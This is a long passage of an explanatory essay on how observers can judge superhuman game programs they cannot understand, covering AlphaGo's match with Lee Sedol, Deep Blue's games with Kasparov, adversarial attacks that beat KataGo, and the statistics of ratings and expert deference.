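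Reporters at the time told a different story from Fan's. Rosen's *Computer program bests world champion 4-1 in strategy game Go* describes AlphaGo making a big mistake early on and coming from behind, and quotes Hassabis calling the game "nail-biting". Both accounts agree that AlphaGo probably missed something, but they disagree on whether it was ever behind. Fan's published estimates never show it losing.

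Lee's apparent gains on the left may have hurt him. At move 79 he made a group safe when he could have pushed out into the centre. Fan thinks Lee would have pushed out in nine games out of ten, and attributes the retreat mainly to a feeling of superiority after those gains. In AlphaGo's analysis, the outcome would have stayed uncertain if Lee had pushed out. Fan is guessing at Lee's state of mind, but if he's right, Lee missed his best chance in the game because he misjudged who was ahead.

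By move 144 AlphaGo's win probability was 92%, though Fan still describes the gap as small. If White led by 3 points, the formula gives a spread of about 2, which is plausible that late in the game. If the lead had not changed since move 68, the spread would have had to shrink to just over a third of its earlier size to produce the same rise in win probability. But some of the rise came from real gains, since Fan says Lee's moves 85 and 87 helped White. Lee played on until move 280 and resigned a few points behind. The win probabilities and the small margin are therefore both credible and consistent with each other.

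These figures are AlphaGo's own estimates, however. It had learned to estimate the winner from games between copies of itself, so 76% was roughly its chance against an equally strong opponent. Its real chance would have been higher against a weaker player, and lower against any player who found something its evaluation missed.

### Move 78

In Game 4, AlphaGo played Black and built a large sphere of influence while Lee collected points elsewhere. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, a retrospective from an online Go school, puts AlphaGo's lead at about ten points. At move 78, Lee wedged a stone between black stones in an area that looked sealed. AlphaGo made a series of bad replies, and Lee rescued stones that had looked lost.

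WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes tweets in which Hassabis said that AlphaGo's value network gave it about a 70% chance of winning at move 79, and that the estimate fell sharply only at move 87. Hassabis identified move 79 as the mistake, so for eight moves AlphaGo was in serious trouble and its estimate did not show it. Anybody relying on that number would have judged the position less accurately than a spectator who had noticed only that Lee's move looked dangerous.

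The 70% is also odd if Black really led by ten points, because the formula then gives that win probability only with a spread of about 19 points. Such a wide spread is possible when one big fight decides the game, but the 70% may also mean that AlphaGo undervalued its position before Lee's move and overvalued it after its own reply.

Reports differed on how good move 78, Lee's wedge, was. According to Hassabis's account of the match, Michael Redmond called it brilliant and said it enabled Lee to win. On the same day, in apetresc's discussion thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), an amateur 4 dan reported that Myungwan Kim and a fellow commentator could not make the wedge work if Black answered correctly, though Gu Li was said to have called it divine. Other players in the thread had heard that Gu Li and Ke Jie, then the top Chinese player, had found variations that favoured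 Lee.

Later computer analysis supports Kim's view. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), an online computer review, used KataGo, an open-source program much stronger than the 2016 AlphaGo, and found that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead after move 78. Go Magic also says that the move should not have worked and that it left Black comfortably ahead. So during the game, professionals weaker than AlphaGo spotted a defence that it missed.

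Lee has described the move in much the same way. In an AFP report carried by Courthouse News when he retired in 2019, he attributed his win to a bug in AlphaGo's response to a tricky move, which Black should not have countered straightforwardly. According to Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, he says in his memoir that he meant to induce a calculation error and would not have played the move against a human. He felt he had cheated, so he played Game 5 without such tricks. The move was theoretically losing, but it was still a good practical choice against an opponent with that weakness.

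### Move 37 and the first three games

In Game 2 AlphaGo played the match's other famous move, move 37, a shoulder hit on the fifth line. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it down towards the edge. Players normally do this closer to the edge, because pressing from the fifth line lets the opponent take solid territory underneath. Google wrote after the match that, based on its data, move 37 and Lee's move 78 each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human.

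AlphaGo's policy network had learned from human games, so it too gave move 37 very little weight. The day after the game, Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that, according to one of the programmers, the move was at the edge of AlphaGo's search, and the variations the search examined then raised it above the alternatives. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, quotes a commentary by Fan that is consistent with this, saying that AlphaGo had predicted a different move for itself and found the shoulder hit only after Lee's move 36.

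This may also help explain Game 4. A search that rarely tries unlikely moves can overlook a dangerous one by the opponent, even if it sometimes finds a brilliant one for its own side, as at move 37. Hassabis did not say in his tweets whether that happened at move 78.

AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would also play move 37, after one other exchange. This is good evidence that the move was sound, because KataGo learned without human games and was not trained to imitate AlphaGo. But it does not show who was ahead, since a player who is behind can also make a good move.

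Redmond thought in March 2016 that Lee had a pretty good chance in Game 2 until the middle game. Then Lee played a few slack moves and, "almost before you notice it", AlphaGo had an advantage. On this account, Lee's chances fell because of errors that a professional could identify in hindsight. There is also less direct evidence that professionals had misjudged a fight at the bottom of the board. A viewer commenting on *AlphaGo to Zero* (2020), Redmond's review of the game, recalled that Takao Shinji, a Japanese professional, thought at the time that the result clearly favoured Lee and could not see what AlphaGo was trying to achieve. The viewer was convinced by Redmond's later explanation that AlphaGo had squeezed Lee from the centre, and that a group of its stones that looked heavy, meaning awkward to defend, was really a source of strength. If that is right, AlphaGo was doing better at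 that stage than Takao and perhaps Lee believed.

Not every professional was confused, though. Two viewers remember Myungwan Kim saying during the live commentary that if AlphaGo knew a certain move worked, Lee had no chance. He understood what the move would require and used that to judge the program's strength.

Game 1 fits Yudkowsky's reading best. Go Magic says that commentators called the position comfortable for Lee, but that in modern AI analysis the game was comfortable for AlphaGo from very early on and its advantage grew steadily after the first fight. A viewer in the LessWrong discussion *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* remembered Redmond expecting Lee to win right up to the resignation. Yet Redmond told the American Go E-Journal afterwards that he had found nothing original in AlphaGo's play, which he called "just plainly strong". He criticised Lee's move 27 as an overplay, an attempt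 to get more than the position allowed, and said he had expected AlphaGo's decisive move 102, which surprised Lee.

So a professional could understand AlphaGo's moves and still be wrong about the score. Yudkowsky's argument combined two obstacles, strange moves and a hidden margin, and in Game 1 the hidden margin seems to have been enough. No single move puzzled Redmond, but he misjudged the position by more than he realised. Blue Roof Politics adds that Lee, in his memoir, recalls sensing within ten moves that AlphaGo had become a strong player. Sensing an opponent's strength is different from knowing who is ahead, and Lee wrote this years after losing.

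Game 3 is barely relevant to the question because, according to Go Magic, AlphaGo came out of the early fighting with a large framework and a clear lead in territory. Lee had tried an aggressive opening that he expected AlphaGo to handle badly.

The verdicts on the disputed moments look like this:

| Disputed moment | Opinion at the time | Later opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1, position in the opening | Comfortable for Lee | Comfortable for AlphaGo |
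| Game 2, AlphaGo's move 37 | Possibly an error | Sound, after one other exchange |
| Game 2, fight at the bottom | Takao: good for Lee | Redmond: good for AlphaGo |
| Game 4, Lee's move 78 | Brilliant, or refutable | Refutable |
| Game 4, AlphaGo's move 79 | Mistake | Mistake |
| Game 5, AlphaGo's move 58 | Blunder | Not losing, but probably not best |

Of the AlphaGo moves that people called mistakes, move 79 was a real one, move 58 was probably a small one, and move 37 was not a mistake. Three moves are too few to give an error rate, and people reviewed these because they are famous. For a fair count, someone would need to run a stronger program over every move that a commentator questioned during the match, including quieter ones such as moves 13 and 15 of Game 2. Game 1 supports Yudkowsky's prediction that Lee's chances sank early while the board looked even, and so does Game 5 if we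 trust AlphaGo's figures. In Game 2 it is unclear when Lee fell behind, and in Game 4 he was behind until AlphaGo blundered and lost.

### Was it only Monte Carlo search?

After Game 4, Yudkowsky acknowledged that the close games might be a quirk of Monte Carlo search. Go programmers knew about this quirk long before AlphaGo. Baudiš (2011) described such programs playing unreasonably when far ahead or far behind. When nearly all simulated games are wins, the difference between a good and a bad move is hard to distinguish from random noise.

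By the earlier formula, if a program leads by 5 points with a spread of 1 and gives away a point for nothing, its win probability falls only from 99.99997% to 99.997%. In 10,000 simulated games it would lose fewer than one on average either way, so the simulations can't reliably show that the move is bad. In *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* (2016), a forum thread about another program, players complained of this behavior. One had played about 30 games against such programs and found that they gave up points easily when leading and did not know what to do when behind. Another recalled AlphaGo making many obvious endgame "mistakes" when the points no longer mattered.

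Morandin and colleagues attribute AlphaGo's suboptimal endgame moves more to its training than to its search. They argue that the moves follow from a reward that counts only winning and losing, and that a win probability near 0 or 1 cannot separate the best move from the rest, however accurately the program computes it. The same applies when AlphaGo is losing and every move looks equally hopeless. After Game 4, Kwon Gap-yong, a professional who had mentored Lee, said that AlphaGo tended to make strange moves in unfavourable conditions.

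Irpan (2016), a blogger who followed the match, had interpreted the same habit the opposite way after Game 2. AlphaGo had given up some free points in the endgame, which commentators called a mistake. Irpan called it "consolidation", meaning that AlphaGo gave up a few points for certain to avoid the risk of losing more in a fight over them. He added that a program that starts playing loosely should frighten its opponent. That is often true, but these programs also play loosely when they are losing, so an observer who doesn't already know who is ahead can't tell whether loose play is a sign of winning or losing.

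The difference between consolidation and noise matters for judging strength. In the worked example, the program gives up nine points to cut its chance of losing from 7% to about 0.1%. In the endgame example, it gives up a point and gets nothing. A player that habitually gives up points for nothing is playing worse Go, even if it wins every game. Some Go players have also argued that the extra points are useful. A contributor to *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* suggested that a larger margin protects against the program's own blind spots, and might be worth more than the small gain in win probability from giving it up. Game 4 showed that such blind spots are a practical concern.

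Neither effect can explain the whole match. Noise swamps the difference between moves only when the program is almost certain to win or lose. In the middle of Game 5, AlphaGo's estimate was around 70%. With a lead of 4 points and a spread of 8, giving away one point lowers the win probability from 69% to 65%. The search should detect a difference that large, so the program should still play for points. The Monte Carlo explanation therefore accounts well for small margins at the end of a won game and for AlphaGo's strange moves once Game 4 was going wrong, but poorly for an opening advantage that commentators could not see.

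The quirk also requires a lead. If AlphaGo wasted points because it was already winning easily, the close finish still hid how far ahead it had been. This holds under both the Monte Carlo explanation and Yudkowsky's original argument, which differ on whether giving up those points made the win any safer.

### How KataGo shows the lead

One remedy is to make the program try to win by more points. Baudiš tested "dynamic komi", which adjusts the score before counting a simulated game as a win or loss, so that single points can change the result even in a one-sided game. Morandin and colleagues built a similar adjustment into SAI. At its extreme setting, SAI always evaluates the position as though it were balanced, so it tries to take every point. They trained it only on the small 9-by-9 board, where it beat a professional and made fewer suboptimal moves than Leela Zero, an open-source program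 similar to AlphaGo.

KataGo, which plays on the full board, is the program most players now use for analysis. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how KataGo learns entirely from games against itself. Its network predicts the winner, the final score and its standard deviation, and who will own each point on the board at the end. The separate predictions of the score and its standard deviation correspond to the lead and the spread in the worked example.

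Wu added these predictions mainly to speed up learning. A loss alone doesn't show which part of the board the program evaluated wrongly, but the final ownership of each point gives direct feedback about that area. Without the ownership and score predictions, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

KataGo also plays for score. Wu gives a win a value of 1 and a loss −1, as in AlphaGo, and then adds a bonus,

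*c* × (2/π) × arctan((*x* − *x*₀) / *b*),

where *x* is the final margin, *x*₀ is the margin the network predicted before the search began, *b* is the width of the board, and *c* sets how much score matters. For most of the main training run *c* was 0.4. On a 19-by-19 board this makes a point near the predicted margin worth about 0.013, as much as a gain of roughly two-thirds of a percentage point in win probability. The arctangent flattens out for large differences, so the program has little reason to gamble on an enormous win.

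KataGo values score as well as winning, which stops it from giving away points for nothing but does not remove its preference for safety. When a program is 5 points ahead, throwing away a point lowers its winning value by only about 0.00006. For KataGo, it also lowers the score bonus by about 200 times that amount, so KataGo keeps the point. The choice between a 12-point lead with a spread of 8 and a 3-point lead with a spread of 1 is closer. The larger lead gains about 0.11 in score bonus but loses about 0.13 in winning value, so KataGo narrowly prefers the safer 3-point lead.

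Wu says that he included the bonus partly to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games, and researchers have used it for that. *PGD* (2022), a dataset of 98,043 professional games, explains that programs which report only a win rate are poorly suited to this, because the rate swings wildly when the score is close and the programs assume a fixed number of compensation points. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) records KataGo's win rate, score difference, uncertainty and ownership for each position. A reader can see that a player is 3 points ahead and almost certain to win, and the ownership map shows where the points are.

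An older game between Lee Sedol and Lee Changho, the dominant player of the generation before him, shows how useful such numbers can be. In *Reviewing Lee Sedol's commented games with KataGo*, a forum thread, an amateur 5 dan ran the game through KataGo. It had Black ahead by 0.3 points at move 82, and by move 100 White had the chance of a 9.6-point lead. The amateur concluded from the play that neither man had seen the position that way. Lee Changho later lost 12.1 points with a single move and still won. If two of the best players in the world could miss a swing of that size, commentators could easily miss one in AlphaGo's games, whatever AlphaGo was trying to maximise.

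KataGo's numbers are estimates too. They assume strong play by both sides, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that KataGo has blind spots. Someone who learns from KataGo that White leads by 3 points may still not understand why.

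## Can moves that nobody understands make a machine look stronger than it is?

In Seoul, people who could not interpret AlphaGo's moves mostly underrated its position. Observers can also make the opposite mistake and think a bad move is deep because a strong machine played it. The best-known example comes from Garry Kasparov's match against Deep Blue in May 1997. Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the last in 19 moves, so IBM's machine won the match 3.5 to 2.5.

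### The odd move in Game 1

Near the end of Game 1, Kasparov had two pawns close to becoming queens and Deep Blue was losing. It could have given check with a rook and played on for a while. Instead, on move 44, it put the rook at the far end of the board, where it stopped neither pawn. Kasparov pushed one of them and the IBM team resigned.

Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, told the radio producer Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that a bug caused the move. He said the program had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, but at the last second the bug made it play a random one. Feng-hsiung Hsu, its chief designer, also blames a bug in his book *Behind Deep Blue*. According to passages quoted in a forum thread, *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the same bug had made a smaller version of the machine give away a pawn in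 a training match, it involved the program's time management, and a member of the team fixed it that night.

Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* made the move famous by arguing that Kasparov had read great depth into it. In Boyd's (2015) summary, Kasparov concluded that the "counterintuitive play must be a sign of superior intelligence". This reading was possible because the check that Deep Blue did not play also seems to lose. Grandmaster John Nunn's 1997 notes, reprinted in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (Friedel, 2014), follow one line for fourteen moves after the check. Anyone who thought Deep Blue had rejected the check because it lost would have had to assume that the machine could calculate about that far ahead.

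At least one expert did something similar years later. In the forum thread, Bob Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, at first dismissed the story of a random move. As another poster pointed out, he had suggested that the rook move might have been the best one Deep Blue saw, which implied an extremely deep search. He accepted that the move came from a bug once someone quoted Hsu's book, which Hyatt had proofread in manuscript.

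The bug is well documented, but there is much less evidence that the move affected Kasparov, and Silver's account of its effect on him is a guess. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the move's logic, but when Foo asked Kasparov through his aide Mig Greengard, the reply was that the idea was ridiculous and the move had not affected his play. Reports from the time fit the denial better. *Oblueterated* (Keene, 1997), a magazine column published before the match ended, printed the rook move without comment and described Kasparov greeting an earlier odd move, a pawn advance in front of Deep Blue's own king, with "barely concealed mirth". *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) says that Kasparov was exuberant after the game and that the machine had played just as he expected.

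### The draw Kasparov gave up

Game 2 is a better documented case of overestimating the machine. Kasparov liked to set traps for computers, which in those days tended to grab material. Greengard told Foo that Kasparov waited for Deep Blue to fall into one, but that it played something much stronger. It could have gone after Kasparov's weak pawns with its queen, but that would have let his pieces become active. Instead it exchanged a pair of pawns and then moved a bishop to a central square, blocking his only source of counterplay.

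Kasparov said later that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger", and he suggested that a person might have helped it. There is a more ordinary explanation in Deep Blue's log, which Hyatt reprints. The program ranked the queen move first until it searched one level deeper, when that move's score fell from 55 to 32 and the bishop move overtook it with 37. Albert Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, found that the leading chess programs of 2015 also exchange pawns first. Kasparov was right that Deep Blue had played very well, but he treated the result of one calculation as evidence of a general ability to judge positions.

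Such an ability should have kept Deep Blue from its next mistake. At move 44 it put its king on the wrong square, and after its next move Kasparov resigned. Chess players on the internet soon found that he could have drawn by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the king cannot escape. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that the drawing line was slightly longer than Deep Blue could search. Kasparov's team told him at lunch the next day. He thought for five minutes before conceding that he had missed the draw, and later said that he had never before resigned a drawn position.

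Kasparov said at the final news conference that the computer had played so brilliantly, he thought it would have ruled out a perpetual check, according to press reports quoted in Wei's *Chasm of comprehension*. Greengard similarly told Foo that Kasparov might have tried for the perpetual check against a human, who could have miscalculated, but gave the computer the benefit of the doubt.

Suppose a human grandmaster in a winning position overlooks a hidden draw one time in ten, and the defender believes a machine does so one time in a thousand. The defender suspects a draw in 90% of the positions where one exists and in 10% of those where none does. Against the human, the suspicion is right half the time, because correct and false suspicions are equally common (0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1). Against the machine, the defender would expect the same suspicion to be right only 0.9% of the time. The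 board looks the same in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from the defender's belief that the machine almost never overlooks a draw.

Even a 0.9% chance is worth checking for a player who is otherwise lost, though, so trust in the machine probably does not fully explain Kasparov's decision to resign. He had been under heavy pressure for more than 40 moves, and Schaeffer and Plaat thought he resigned to avoid dragging out the humiliation. He also gave his explanation after losing the match, when being misled by brilliant play was a more comfortable explanation than simply missing a draw.

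### When the expert should give way

Kasparov's reasoning was an informal version of a principle that Yudkowsky later defended for very strong programs. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to you within a domain if you can't predict the direction of the errors in its estimates and can't think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it chooses. An efficient agent can still make mistakes, as long as you can't identify them.

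The comparison is with share prices. They are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably say which ones will rise by 10% next month. If a relative claims he can, you assume he is mistaken before hearing his reasons.

Yudkowsky applied this to AlphaGo during the Lee match: "The human pros thought AlphaGo was making mistakes. Ha ha." He argued that when an expert and the program disagree about a move, we should presume the expert is wrong, just as an observer who trusts Deep Blue assumes that its odd moves are good. Game 4 made him drop the claim for AlphaGo but not for chess, where he thought even the smartest human could not see a flaw unaided.

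Arbital's article makes a weaker claim. It says that even modern chess programs, which are far stronger than any human, are not so good that every apparent mistake must be secretly clever. It advises ordinary players to defer completely to the program, but makes an exception for an International Grandmaster with hours to think. Yudkowsky was writing about what an expert sees at a glance, so the two claims may be compatible. A comment below the article argues that a program which isn't efficient at chess can't be playing superhuman chess. Either way, that overstates the case, because Go programs can be superhuman and still make errors that people can predict.

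### Beating KataGo with bad Go

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a deliberate search for such errors. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves in those games, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. As it improved, the researchers matched it against later versions of KataGo and let those versions search more.

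The first successful attack relied on a technicality in the scoring rules that computers use. The adversary got KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead by the computer's count. The researchers blocked this by changing when KataGo could pass, then trained again. The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 simulated continuations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million simulations per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

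The program that beats KataGo plays Go poorly. In over 2,300 games on a public server it ranked as a near-beginner, and a novice on the team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. This creates a cycle in which the program beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and nearly anyone with some experience beats the program. Czarnecki and colleagues expected such cycles to become rare among the strongest players, but this one includes KataGo, the strongest public Go program.

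The attack exploits how KataGo evaluates groups of stones that form a ring. The adversary sets up a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring, which the adversary slowly encloses from outside and then captures. Kellin Pelrine, an expert amateur on the team, analysed one such game on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. By move 9 KataGo put its chance of winning above 90%, which was fair because the adversary had opened badly. Just before move 189, KataGo could still have saved its ring with moves that even someone who had played for a few months might have found, but it didn't, and it lost by 83.5 points.

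In another game KataGo's estimate was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250, above 99% at move 254 and below 1% again by move 266. A commentator relying on that number would have been less accurate than a beginner who noticed the ring was nearly surrounded.

People can also carry out the attack. Pelrine learned it from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then playing on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving it 3, 5 and 9 handicap stones. With nine stones, a professional would win practically every game against any opponent. According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023), other players have used the method against several more programs, including Tencent's Fine Art.

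KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it, yet the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before they published it. Efficiency compares the agent's choices with the best you can think of, and as far as anyone knows, nobody had thought of this method. Now a strong amateur who has studied it can predict the error and cause it at will. Until people find a weakness, a program that has it looks the same from outside as one that doesn't. So a program can stop being efficient relative to people because they have learned something, even though the program hasn't changed.

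### Attempts to repair it

More search helps KataGo a little. In eight of ten positions where it had missed its last chance to win, it found a winning move when given 500,000 simulations. But the adversary trained against deeper search set traps that took longer to play out. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost while using a million simulations per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

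In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it won again after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: this one, after KataGo had trained with it for longer; nine alternating rounds of attack and defence; and a transformer, which is a different kind of neural network. In every row of the table after the first two, the attacker had trained against the defended program.

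| Program | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
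| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer experiment tested one explanation for the flaw. KataGo's network is convolutional, meaning that it combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that the network uses local rules to assess whether a group is safe, and that these rules fail on big rings. The transformer does not process the board this way, but it had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect the training method. A program that only plays copies of itself may never face an opponent that tries to build rings, so it has little chance to learn that they are dangerous.

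They also found an attack that does not involve rings. The adversary set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones, apparently to take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position made the recapture illegal. The adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations per move, but won much less often when KataGo searched more.

The defences have made attacks take more computation. A new adversary trained against the program from the nine rounds won 81% of games at 512 simulations per move but only 4% at 4,096. Training against one fixed attack took little computation and worked well each time, so Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually close the gap. None of the three defences made KataGo as hard to fool as a person, and a human expert could still carry out several of the attacks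 by hand. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, and KataGo has trained further since then, so attacks may now succeed less often.

Yudkowsky had allowed for something like this after AlphaGo lost Game 4. He described a "Kasparov Window", in which a machine is partly superhuman but still has flaws that a person can understand and exploit, and so can sometimes be beaten. He thought the window might be wider than he had assumed. Eight years later KataGo was still in that window, although it is much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016.

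### A problem from 1713

In the adversarial games, an opponent steers KataGo into positions it misjudges. Problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron* had exposed a similar weakness earlier, without any opponent. Inoue Dosetsu Inseki, then the strongest recognised player in Japan, compiled this collection of Go problems in 1713, and the 120th may be the hardest ever composed. The solver must find the best play for both sides from a crowded position, where an early choice can matter a hundred moves later. People have spent many years on the problem and written books about it without settling the answer.

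KataGo's developer wrote on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm where he worked, that all the strong programs up to then, including KataGo, missed most of the key moves in this position. They had learned from ordinary games, but this position depends on unusual shapes and on large fights in which one mistake decides the outcome. Human analysts who had studied the problem could see that the programs were wrong, so in this position people were right to trust their own judgement over a superhuman machine's.

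He then trained KataGo for a week, starting about 70% of its practice games from the problem or from positions that arise in it, many of them taken from people's attempted solutions. He did not tell the program which moves people thought best. KataGo rediscovered most of the surprising ideas that people had found. It found one of the strangest moves in the accepted solution only in the last few days. The best human analysis had Black winning by 3 points, but KataGo's new moves led to White winning by 1 or 2. Early human study seemed to support the new moves, though the developer did not regard the matter as settled, and in some lines KataGo's estimates were still far off.

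An observer therefore could not have settled a disagreement about this problem by asking which side was stronger at Go. KataGo was superhuman in ordinary games both before and after that week, but the experts were right to reject its evaluation of this position before the training and probably should give it a lot of weight now.

### Against a perfect player

The best way to check a program for mistakes is to compare its moves with perfect play. Nobody can calculate perfect play for a whole game of Go, but in some endgames the board splits into small separate areas, and a solver can calculate it exactly. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, used such a solver on puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames. In these puzzles, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play.

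KataGo played matches against the solver from a set of positions that arise when both sides play some of these puzzles perfectly. Using a strong network and 500 simulations per move, it kept the win in 90.8% of the matches. It won every match from a second, easier set of positions. The original 22 puzzles, most of which have only one or two winning moves, were harder. KataGo chose a winning move 58% of the time using its network alone and 74% of the time with 100 simulations.

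More search did not reliably help. As Husna and Müller increased the simulations to about 100,000, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move with a short search but switched to a losing one with a longer search. In another, where only one move wins, its search ended up focusing almost entirely on a losing move. They cite similar results in chess, where the program Leela Chess Zero sometimes chose the right move without searching and the wrong one after a short search.

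These errors show that KataGo is some way from perfect, but most players could not have pointed them out. Many involve long, narrow corridors of empty points worth nearly the same amount, in games decided by half a point. Someone who knows the mathematics can work out the right order to play them in, but an ordinary strong player has little chance of seeing it during a game. KataGo could therefore lose one match in ten to the solver in these endgames and still be efficient relative to nearly everyone who plays against it.

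### What an odd move tells an observer

A defender of Yudkowsky's claim can reply that all these failures are unusual. Large rings hardly ever occur in games between people, composed problems are meant to be hard, and an expert would not have seen KataGo's flaw just by watching it play, since people found it only by training another program against it. In ordinary positions the programs have an overwhelming record. ELF OpenGo, an open-source program weaker than KataGo, won all twenty of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. If one of them had disagreed with it about a quiet move in the middle of a game, the program would probably have been right.

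The reply is mostly right, but ordinary and unusual positions are harder to separate than it implies. KataGo's developer wrote that big fights and odd shapes were known weaknesses of the top programs even in normal games, and that people could sometimes outplay them there. In Game 4 of the Lee match, Myungwan Kim saw the right answer to Lee's move 78 when AlphaGo did not, and he did so without the help of a program trained to find it.

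The arithmetic from Kasparov's case shows how much the reliability of an expert's objection depends on the kind of position. Suppose an expert objects to 90% of a program's real mistakes and to 10% of its sound moves. If the program errs in one position in a thousand, an objection is right 0.9% of the time, and the expert should give way. If the program errs in nine out of ten positions that contain a large ring, the same expert's objections in those positions are right almost 99% of the time. An expert who always defers because the program usually wins is wrongly applying the first error rate to positions with large rings.

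An odd move by a machine whose strength nobody has established is very weak evidence either way, because a bug like Deep Blue's produces odd moves, and so does deep calculation. If the machine has a long record of wins, the move is probably good in the kind of position where it earned that record. The presumption is weaker in a few situations that an observer can recognise without understanding the move:

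- The game is already decided, so the program may see almost no difference between good and bad moves.
- The position contains shapes or fights that rarely come up in the program's training.
- The opponent has had time to study the program and may be steering it somewhere.

The expert's objection also counts for more when it comes with a concrete line of play. Someone who thinks a Go program has blundered can take the other side and play on from that position. Kasparov could have done the same in Game 2 by playing the queen move that led to the draw and making Deep Blue answer it.

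## How can strength be measured without understanding the moves?

Playing on from a disputed position helps because the result is easier to judge than the move. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) studied the same problem outside games. He asked how a novice with no reliable opinion of their own could choose between two experts who contradict each other. He thought that novices could sometimes have good reasons to trust an expert, whereas John Hardwig had argued that such trust is bound to be blind. Goldman looked for these reasons in the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree, credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

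Novices struggle to judge experts by their arguments, because they usually can't check the premises or tell how well those premises support the conclusion. Goldman allows that an expert who answers every objection probably knows more than a rival who answers none, but a practised debater can give the same impression, and AlphaGo gave no arguments to judge.

Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence than it looks. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that a second expert adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose a professional is twice as likely to predict that Lee will beat AlphaGo if Lee is the stronger player. If ten professionals make that prediction independently, the odds in Lee's favour are multiplied by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If nine of them repeat what the first one thinks, the odds only double.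 Before the Lee match, many experts were relying on the same five games AlphaGo had played against Fan Hui, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than their number suggested.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can check an expert's past answers even if they couldn't judge them at the time, because a question can be out of their reach at one time and easy at another. Few people could work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. If the same person keeps getting such predictions right, novices can conclude that the person knows something they don't, without learning any astronomy. Lucky guessing is an unlikely explanation when there are thousands of possible answers, as there are when a doctor picks a medicine.

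Goldman was writing about knowledge and set aside skills such as playing the violin or billiards, but his argument applies even more easily to Go, because a game's result can be checked within hours. He also admits that novices can only occasionally find out an expert's record. A juror, for example, can't look up how often each expert witness has been right.

### Counting wins

A rating turns a track record into a number. Under the Elo system, which chess and many other games use, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score on average

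1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players score 50%. A gap of 400 points gives 1 / (1 + 0.1), or 91%, because every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. In the other direction, a win rate *p* corresponds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)) points. A player who wins 55% of the games is therefore only about 35 points stronger than the opponent.

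Small differences in strength take many games to detect. Over *n* games between equal players, the observed win rate typically differs from 50% by about 0.5/√*n*, which is 5 percentage points for 100 games. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, so reducing it to 5 points takes about 385 games. Even then, a player whose true win rate is 55% will have an observed win rate above that margin only about half the time. Detecting the difference four times out of five takes about 780 games.

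DeepMind used a test of this size when it trained AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that each new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. A new network that was no better would have passed about 2% of the time.

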